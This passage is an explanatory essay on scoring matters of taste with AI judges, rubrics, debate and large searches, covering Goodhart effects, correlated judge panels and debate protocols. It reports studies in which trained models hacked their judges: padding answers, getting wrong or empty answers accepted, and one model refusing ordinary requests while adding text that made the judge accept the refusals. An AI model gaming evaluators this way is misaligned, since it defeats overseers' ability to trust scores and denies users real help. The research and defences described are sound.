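When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how models can also learn to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria.

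The items in a rubric may themselves be matters of taste, so a rubric for fiction can turn one large question of taste into 13 smaller ones. When Motwani and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a separate score for each story, the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, with GPT-5.2 as judge, fell from 73.9 to 55.7 percent. The same change barely mattered for health advice, where the improvement fell from 14.6 to 13.4 percent. They explain that a judge can more easily verify whether a response lists all the side effects of a treatment than whether a story has a clear plot structure.

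Judges may also favor qualities that the rubric items leave out. On another writing benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus gave the trained model's stories a lower average rubric score than the untrained model's, 40.0 against 40.8. But when it compared the stories directly, it chose the trained model's 59 percent of the time.

### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

A judge that compares options in pairs never has to decide what a score of 7 means. The results still have to become a ranking, and a simple count of wins is unfair to an option that happened to face strong rivals. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each option *i* a strength *s<sub>i</sub>*, such that

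$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

The second form uses Elo ratings, where *s* = 10<sup>*R*/400</sup> and *R* is the option's rating. After each match, the rating changes by *K*(*S* − *P*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *P* is the predicted chance of winning, and *K* sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a new proposal rated 1200 meets one rated 1400, and *K* is 32. The new proposal has about a 24 percent chance of winning, so it gains about 24 points if it wins and loses about 8 if it doesn't.

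Ratings also reduce the number of comparisons needed. Comparing each of 1,000 proposals with every other takes 499,500 matches. Motwani and colleagues note that when the Bradley–Terry model holds, on the order of *G* log *G* well-chosen matches can recover the ranking of *G* options. For 1,000 proposals, that is roughly 10,000 matches.

In the model, a single scale of strength explains every result. If a judge's verdicts on three openings form a cycle, all three get the same rating, as though the judge couldn't tell them apart.

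### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses such a tournament to choose among scientific hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several agents built on Gemini 2.0. One agent generates hypotheses from a scientist's research goal and the published literature, and another reviews them. A ranking agent gives each new hypothesis a rating of 1200 and matches it against others, preferably similar ones. It simulates a scientific debate of several turns to pick a winner among highly rated hypotheses, and makes a quick comparison for the rest. A further agent combines or refines the leading hypotheses, and the new versions compete with the old ones.

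Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses for 203 research goals into ten groups by when the system had produced them. Later groups had higher ratings, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, the system's hypotheses were eventually rated above the best guesses of the experts who had set the goals. But the ratings came from the system's own ranking agent, so a rise means that the hypotheses increasingly met that agent's criteria. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the ratings don't rest on independent ground truth.

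The comparison with human opinion covered only 11 of the goals. Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other AI models without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36. Random rankings would average 2.5 for each model, and with so few goals they would often produce a lead of that size.

Laboratory tests give better evidence that some of the hypotheses were good. Cancer specialists chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked candidates for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. In a later round, the researchers tested three drugs with no earlier evidence for this use. One of them was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against non-cancerous cells, but it was less potent against two other leukaemia lines than against the non-cancerous cells. The specialists picked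 from the top of the list, so nobody knows whether the drugs at the bottom would have done worse. Testing a few of those would have helped check whether the tournament's ranking predicts laboratory results.

Giving a judge more information can change its verdict considerably. Gottweis and colleagues asked the reviewing agent to rate the novelty of ideas that other scientists had already published. Its average rating was 6.1 out of 10 without web search and 2.4 with it. A ranking from a thousand matches judged without search would have been precise but based partly on ignorance of the literature.

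### Why 10,000 judges can be worth two

Developers often use a panel of judge models, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel. Suppose each of *n* judges estimates an option's quality with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average combines each judge's own variance with the covariance of every pair:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\rho\sigma^2=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

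More judges shrink only the second term in the brackets. If ρ is 0.5, the average of 10,000 judges has a variance of 0.50005σ². Two independent judges would achieve 0.5σ². In general, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.5, a panel of ten is already worth 1.8 judges, so the other 9,990 together add less than a fifth of a judge.

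A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt, using pairs with trusted labels.

| Panel | Mean error correlation | Independent judges it is worth |
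|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

*RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation among 13 judges of 0.49 on two datasets labelled by people and 0.71 on one labelled by GPT-4. At those correlations, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively.

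Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected from independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

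Treating the votes as independent can also make noise look like a real difference. Hossain and colleagues simulated studies in which ten judges compared 100 pairs of responses. On one type of task, 28 percent of these studies showed a statistically significant difference when all 1,000 votes were counted separately, but not when each pair counted as one observation.

The number of independent judges a panel is worth doesn't measure how good each judge is. The three leading models in the table were worth 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. A mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker models was worth 3.8 and was right 91.5 percent of the time. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3 percent of the time against 68.0. Neither difference is large for tests of 400 and 300 pairs. In *SLMJury* (2026),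 where judges had to decide whether answers were correct, the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

Measuring any of these correlations requires labels, because an error is a departure from the correct answer. A publisher whose ten judge models all prefer the quarrel has no such label. The models may have independently picked the better opening, or they may share a bias toward dramatic scenes, and their votes would look the same in both cases. The publisher could estimate ρ from pairs of openings that trusted editors have already judged, but this would measure errors only against those editors' standard.

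### One faulty step in a billion

In a debate, two AI models take opposite sides of a question, and a judge who may know much less than either decides who wins. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training models this way in a 2018 paper, whose digit experiment 12 models were later asked to reproduce. The loser is penalised by as much as the winner is rewarded, so each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can recognise a mistake when a debater points it out.

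*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose the answer depends on a computation of a billion small steps. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts the computation or names one step that he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Alice loses, and if it is right, Bob's objection fails. Every step passes this check if Alice is honest, but to be dishonest she must include at least one faulty step for Bob to find.

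For a computation of *m* steps, the judge needs to read at most

$$\log_2 m+3$$

bits. For a billion steps that is about 33 bits: 30 to learn which step Bob has named, one for Alice's result there and two for its inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same economy extends to every problem that debate can decide efficiently. These include very hard problems, such as working out which player can force a win in many board games.

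Research arguments can have a similar structure. Suppose Alice claims that a lie detector works in 14 of 20 settings, and Bob replies that in one of those 14 settings, the test questions also appeared in the training data. When Alice denies it, Bob names the file and the line. A judge who understands nothing about lie detectors can open the file and check whether the questions are there.

The proof depends on the judge being right about the last step. It models human judgement as an "oracle" that correctly answers any sufficiently small question. That assumption is reasonable when someone is checking whether a sentence appears in a file, but it is a strong one when they are deciding whether the sentence is moving.

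### Flaws that neither side can find

Alice doesn't have to write out a billion steps if she can break her claim into a few large parts and let Bob choose one to break down further. Such recursive debates are much shorter, but a dishonest debater can exploit them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to explain the problem.

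Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes, and Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one, and no known method on an ordinary computer can do that in a reasonable time. If he picks the wrong interval, Alice's claim about it is true and she wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has also come up in experiments with human debaters.

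In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a claim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and defends that view in the next round. If exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice's best choice is probably a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gets very little reward for hiding the flaw.

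But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by being slightly doubtful about many claims. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a stable argument, meaning that if each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *k*ε of changing, for some modest number *k*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The majority would change only if a quarter of the supporting studies were flawed, so *k* is 4. If the conclusion needs all 50 of its supporting claims to be true, *k* is 50. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects even a correct conclusion.

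The guaranteed margin can also be small. An honest Alice can secure an average payoff of 1/*k*<sup>*d*+1</sup> in a debate with *d* levels. For *k* = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, but the final round alone can change the payoff by as much as 1. Training would have to detect this small advantage among much larger random variations. An early version of the main theorem also had an error in its definition of stability, which a later revision corrected.

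### What happens when models debate

People seem to judge better after reading a debate, at least on factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. It started below 50 percent because the researchers deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one of the two answers.

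Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent. Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges, so some of these changes could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did not do significantly better. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority switched sides more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

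In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest when a critic helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, raising a balanced measure of accuracy by 7 to 16 points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds added no measurable improvement.

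Debate can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the answer key reached 77.3 percent. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because long critiques swayed the judge whether or not they were right. They suggest subjective value judgements as a possible use for the method but did not test any.

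The main danger for matters of taste is that judges may reward rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined debates in which one debater's argument exploited a common error of human reasoning. Judges sided with that debater in 121 of 194 cases. Only 13 judges alluded to the bias when explaining their decision, and 8 of those still sided with the debater who exploited it. Judges who looked for inconsistencies in the stories did better, siding with that debater in 2 of 8 cases.

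The debaters' preferences may also affect the result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for the side they already favoured. If both copies of a model prefer the quarrel, the copy defending the weather is at a disadvantage, and the judge may mistake its weaker arguments for a flaw in the paragraph it defends.

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with known answers. A direct test for research taste would have models debate the 92 pairs of safety proposals in TASTE and check whether the judge's choices moved closer to the researchers'. With so few pairs, the test could detect only a large improvement.

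### Taking a dispute about taste apart

For debate to settle which opening is better, the disagreement must lead down to steps that any competent judge would decide in the same way. Suppose the weather's advocate argues that the quarrel is confusing. The case might rest on four claims:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The quarrel names five people in its first six lines | Count them |
| New readers lose track of who is speaking | Ask some readers |
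| Readers who lose track are more likely to give up | Run a trial with two versions |
| An opening that loses such readers is a worse opening | No check that both sides must accept |

Debate works well on the first claim. If the paragraph names only three people, the debater defending the quarrel can refute the argument by pointing to the line. So debate can expose a bad argument about taste even when nobody could prove a good one. The second and third claims need new evidence, which debaters can request but cannot produce by arguing. The fourth is the premise that connects the facts to the verdict, and a novelist who writes for patient readers can reject it without making a mistake.

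Breaking the fourth claim down further doesn't help. The advocate could say that novels should respect their readers' time, and the novelist could reply that some readers want to work. The claims get smaller, but none can be checked like a line in a file. A judge will still have an opinion on each one, and the debate will still produce a winner. Formally, the judge's opinions replace the oracle, so the protocol computes what follows from that judge's taste. A judge with different opinions could reach the opposite verdict from an equally faultless debate.

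A judge can check more in disputes over research. About a quarter of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues sorted came from a misread proposal or unfamiliarity with earlier work, and a debater could settle these by quoting the proposal or the earlier work. Disagreements over how much weight to give novelty or importance depend on a premise like the fourth claim.

Some aesthetic judgements also fail the stability condition. An editor may feel that the weather paragraph works because its rhythm, its one odd adjective and its delayed mention of the coffin depend on one another. An argument for this judgement fails if any part of it is wrong, so an opponent can defeat it by raising a slight doubt about each part. An argument that the paragraph is clear, vivid, short and funny gives separate reasons, and would still hold if one or two of them were wrong. Training by debate could therefore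 favour paragraphs with many easily listed merits over paragraphs whose effect depends on the whole.

Debate may still help two editors who never agree. If they trace the argument to the first step where they differ, they may find that one of them has misread a line, or that they predict different reactions from readers, which a trial could test. They may also find that they agree about everything in the two paragraphs but want different kinds of novel.

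## What strong search does to an imperfect score

A publisher who can score openings with a judge model, a rubric or a debate could have agents write 10,000 openings for the novel instead of two, and keep the one with the highest score. That opening would probably be better than a typical one. But an opening can score highly because it is good or because the scoring method made an error in its favour, and a larger search finds more extreme cases of both. This is the problem behind Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

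### The best of 10,000

Suppose a judge gives each opening the score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the opening's true quality, in standard deviations above the average opening, and *X* is the judge's error. Suppose also that *V* and *X* are independent and follow the same normal distribution. This judge is fairly good, since it picks the better of two random openings 75 percent of the time, about as often as the outside researchers agreed with the labels in TASTE.

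The average quality of openings with a score of *u* is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\frac{u}{2}$$

The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score is about 5.4. Only half of that, 2.7, is quality. The best of the 10,000 openings has a quality of about 3.9. A perfect judge could have found an opening as good as the winner among fewer than 200 candidates.

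Errors of this kind waste much of the search but never make it harmful. With a million openings, the winner's quality rises to 3.4.

### A few enormous errors

Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. Half of the errors now lie between 1.15 and 2, a narrower range than in the normal case, and the judge picks the better of two random openings about 80 percent of the time. But one error in 10,000 is larger than 100. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because its extreme values become rare only slowly.

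| Openings searched | Quality of the real best | Quality of the winner, normal errors | Quality of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, the winner of a large search gets its score almost entirely from one huge error, and it is about as good as an opening picked at random. The judge that did better on pairs is therefore useless for a large search, and a test on a few hundred pairs would probably not reveal the problem.

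Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as selection gets stricter, average quality falls back to where it started if the errors in the score have much heavier tails than quality does. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

Training can go wrong in the same way while barely changing the model. If one answer in 1,000 is overrated by 1,000 points and the rest don't change, the average score rises by one point. When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model can be close to zero for such a small change.

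It is less clear whether real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two small open reward models and found mostly light tails. They warn that future reward models may differ, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

Best-of-*n* selection, which draws *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, is also less exposed to errors in the score than training is. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a class of errors with thinner tails than 1/*x*², the winning score can grow only about as fast as a power of log *n*. This limits how inflated the score can become, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the increase reflects better quality.

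### The curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains the classic measurements. Human opinions were too expensive to collect at the necessary scale, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then used a proxy's score to select a language model's answers or to train the language model, and measured how the gold score changed.

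They measured how far selection had moved the answers from the model's usual ones by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. For best-of-*n* selection this has an exact formula, and the gold score *R* followed a simple curve:

$$d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}},\qquad R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly overoptimisation sets in. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the score peaks at about 150 candidates, with a gain of 1. The gain falls to 0.81 by 10,000 candidates and to zero by about 24 million.

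Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted results for as many as 60,000. For reinforcement learning the best fit was *d*(α − β log *d*), with different coefficients. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection.

If the proxy's errors were independent and normal, more search would always help, so such errors cannot explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and a strong search will then find answers that are far too long.

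These experiments probably understate the problem for taste. The gold standard was a model, so the curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### Judges, rubrics and stories

Later studies found similar curves when language models were the judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines the problem as training that increases the bias.

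In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and regularly graded it with a stronger one. On a separate set of health questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

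A more accurate judge removes only part of the problem, because the rubric may leave things out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three leading models compared a model's answers from before and after it was trained with a strong judge. They preferred the later answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. The later answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9 percent penalised mistakes or unwanted material. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong, and the same is surely true of a novel's opening.

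Letting a judge reason before it scores helps, but a model can still learn to exploit it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger gold-standard judge, then used them to train other models. When the small judges scored without reasoning, the trained models' gold-standard scores eventually collapsed, whatever the small judge's size. When they reasoned first, those scores kept rising. But the researchers read the answers and found that one model was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to accept the refusals as correct. The trick also worked on a different judge in a public benchmark, where this small model won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons and outranked several much stronger models.

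After training, a judge that didn't reason agreed with the gold standard almost as well as one that did, scoring 87.8 against 89.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect. These ordinary accuracy tests gave little sign of the difference that appeared when a model trained against the judges.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer to mathematics problems that judges sometimes mark as correct. If a model gives *N* answers per training step, a fraction *p* of them are of a certain kind, and the judge accepts a fraction *f* of those, the flaw earns

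$$N\,p\,f$$

rewards per step. In all 12 of the main runs where a model learned to exploit a flaw, the first one it exploited had the highest value of this product. Only six times was it also the flaw that the judge accepted most often. Of two closely related judges, the more accurate one was exploited in three runs out of three and the other in one out of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare, so an accepted empty answer stood out. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty answers in the model's earlier training, because the original model produced only 19 in 174,760 attempts. That rate, about one in 9,200, is too low to matter in a small training run, but a search through 10,000 answers would find about one on average.

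Scores for creative writing have similar flaws. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that training against an ordinary reward model produced responses 45 percent longer than the paper's own method did, with seven times as much text explaining or praising the writing. Small judge models can also score oddity as creativity. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), one judge asked to pick the more creative text favored unusual text whether or not it was a story.

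Larger models are vulnerable too. Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich rewrote a plain scene of a man walking in the rain in increasingly strange ways. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave high literary ratings even to versions that were close to nonsense, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge commented that people may not be very different. Even so, an editor choosing between two sensible openings might never encounter this flaw, but agents searching 10,000 increasingly strange ones probably would.

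### Spending compute on the check

More compute can also improve the checking of candidates, as well as their supply. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer each question many times, check its own answers and choose one. This raised its reasoning results above those of o1-preview, a model built for reasoning. The checking became more accurate as the model drew more answers, partly because comparing answers helps locate mistakes. Without such methods, however, leading models were remarkably weak at checking answers.

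*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that require long web searches. One asks for a video game from 1992 and gives clues about other games in the series. The open model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 searches on average to propose an answer, but only 18 to check one against the clues.

Checking answers was therefore an efficient use of compute. Taking the most common of eight answers gave an accuracy of 35.7 percent. Raising the number of answers to 32 took about 560 more searches per question and brought accuracy to 40.8 percent. Having the model check the original eight answers took only about 100 more searches per question and brought accuracy to 45 percent. The test had just 100 questions, so the difference between 40.8 and 45 percent may be due to chance, but checking required far fewer additional searches.

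The earlier example of the 10,000 openings gives a similar result. If the judge reads each opening *k* times with independent normal errors and averages its scores, the winner's quality is

$$\frac{3.85}{\sqrt{1+1/k}}$$

Reading each of 10,000 openings four times gives 3.4, the same as reading each of a million openings once. The publisher needs 40,000 verdicts instead of a million and generates far fewer openings.

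This works only if rereading removes the errors. Judge models share many of their mistakes, and if half of the error variance is the same in every reading, the winner's quality can never exceed about 3.1. Rereading also doesn't remove a rare, enormous error that the judge repeats each time.

Both studies used tasks with known answers. The clues about the video game define what a correct answer is, and conflicts between two answers can reveal mistakes in reasoning. Two good openings can differ in every sentence without either being wrong, so a judge learns much less from comparing them. Zeng and colleagues didn't use a checker for one set of questions that were nearly as hard to check as to solve.

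### Held-out tests and fresh labels

An obvious defence is to test the results with a score that played no part in the selection. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the stronger judge's scores showed that training should have stopped at about step 240. That judge cost 20 times as much as the cheap one, so they used it only once every 20 steps, which gave them 30 versions of the model to compare. Choosing the best of 30 puts little selection pressure on the stronger judge's score.

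A score is no longer held out if agents can consult it freely, as the automated alignment researchers could. Even a score that is held out can share the training judge's weaknesses. The model that learned to refuse requests had never trained directly on the gold-standard judge, yet that judge overrated its answers too. Human researchers discovered this by reading the answers, which takes time and works only when a reader can spot the trick.

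*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model answers questions with the rubric in view, and the method measures how much less probable those answers would be without it. This gap narrows as the model learns what the rubric rewards. When the gap stops narrowing, the model has probably stopped improving. In four training runs, the measure's correlation with the verdicts of a panel of three leading models ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. But the panel applied the same rubric, so the measure gives no warning about qualities that the rubric omits.

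Fresh human labels deal with a different weakness, which is that a judge trained on ordinary answers may misjudge the strange ones that selection produces. People can label some of those answers and developers can retrain the judge on them. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds, with a new judge for each, raises the final gold score by

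$$\beta d\log k$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount but needs twice as many batches of labels. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round, and the paper did not test it.

Collecting enough labels takes a long time. In the 2022 experiments, proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The TASTE researchers spent ten minutes on each proposal. At that rate, reading and discussing 2,000 pairs of new research proposals would take about 670 hours. A modern judge may need fewer comparisons, since it starts with more knowledge.

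The result also depends on who does the labelling. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to writing from prompted AI models 82.7 percent of the time, while lay readers had no clear preference. After the models were fine-tuned on books, both groups preferred the AI writing. A judge retrained on lay readers' labels might have missed a fault in the prompted models' writing that was obvious to experts.

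### Unlike scorers and lighter selection

An answer that exploits one judge's flaw may not score well with another, so using several judges offers some protection. That protection is weak where the judges make the same mistakes, and using several multiplies the computation needed for scoring. Yang and colleagues get some of the benefit from a single judge by leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no one criterion is always there for the model to exploit. This requires no extra calls to the judge.

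Randomly omitting criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with about half the criteria missing, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peak was only slightly higher with criteria missing. Random omission also cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts, and presents this as a complement to defences that act during training.

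Developers can also repair flaws one at a time, but the model may then exploit another. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to block one kind of empty answer, and each time the model learned to exploit a different kind. They had recorded a prediction of which kind it would be before training, and were right in three of the four runs. To measure how often the model produced each kind of empty answer, they needed only about 5 percent as many answers as a training run uses. But the method covers only flaws that someone has already listed.

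Searching less is the simplest defence. If the judge's errors are normally distributed, choosing from 100 openings instead of 10,000 lowers the winner's quality by almost a full standard deviation. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the smaller search gives the better result, though not a good one. A publisher who doesn't know which kind of errors the judge makes can have readers compare the winners of searches of different sizes, for example 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. If readers stop preferring the winners of the larger searches, there is no reason to search further.

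Penalising a model for drifting from its reference version has worked poorly as a substitute. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent the collapse. Capping the score is more promising against enormous errors, because it limits how much an answer can gain from one mistake. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But if the cap is low enough to matter, the judge's scores no longer distinguish an excellent opening from a very good one.

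### Predictions on the record

Agents that run experiments can also game a score by changing the hypothesis after seeing the result. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a system for research on four-legged robots. The system records each prediction and its outcome on a card that cannot be altered. A separate component stores the user's research taste, and no other part may make subjective judgements. The system rejected one of its own hypotheses and found a bottleneck that people had overlooked. This was one project, so it is hard to say how much the cards contributed.

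Recording predictions in advance takes almost no compute and prevents a failed forecast from being passed off later as a success. It also makes the earlier findings about overoptimisation more convincing, because some of the predictions in two of the studies were made before the results were known. But a forecast can only be checked against an outcome, so recording predictions doesn't help judge whether an opening is beautiful.

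Agents could also fill their cards with safe predictions, such as that the detector will do better than chance. A research group could discourage this by rewarding a prediction only for how much it improves on an independent forecast, but it would then also need to obtain that forecast.

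## Judgements with no shared right answer

Held-out tests and fresh labels help only if there is a real quality that a score could fail to measure. Some people doubt that calling one of the novel's two openings "better" describes such a quality. They think agents can find out which opening readers or editors like, and that there is nothing further to find. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century, and their answers differ in how much they leave for a large search to discover.

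### A key in the wine barrel

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of feeling but denied that everyone's feelings are equally good guides. Some people notice more, have had more practice, have compared more works, think more clearly and judge with less prejudice. Hume took the joint verdict of such critics as the standard of taste. If works have pleased readers in many countries for centuries, as Homer's have, that is further evidence of their merit, because fashion and envy fade with time.

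Hume illustrates the first quality with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Others laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom.

Agents could run the same test on judges of prose. They could plant an anachronism or a sentence copied from another book in a chapter, and record which judges notice. The agents would know the right answer because they had made the change. They could also hide the authors' names to test for prejudice. A search could thus identify judges who meet most of Hume's conditions, and then poll them.

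But the key proves only that there was iron and leather in the barrel, not how much a hint of iron should count against a wine. Critics who notice a great deal still disagree about how to weigh what they notice. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, collects examples of such disagreements. Tolstoy felt repulsion and tedium on reading *Hamlet* and *Macbeth*. Virginia Woolf called Joyce's *Ulysses* an "illiterate, underbred book", while Vladimir Nabokov thought it the greatest masterpiece of twentieth-century prose.

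Hume thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard could settle such differences. Polling more critics would show how common each preference is, but it wouldn't make them agree.

The test of time is hard to speed up. Agents could simulate the readers of 2126, but only from what people have written so far. A model trained only on text from before 1900 could instead practise by predicting which books published in 1900 people would still be reading a century later. This would measure how well the model forecasts which books last, and books may last partly through luck, like the successful songs in the Music Lab experiment.

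### A hundred voices

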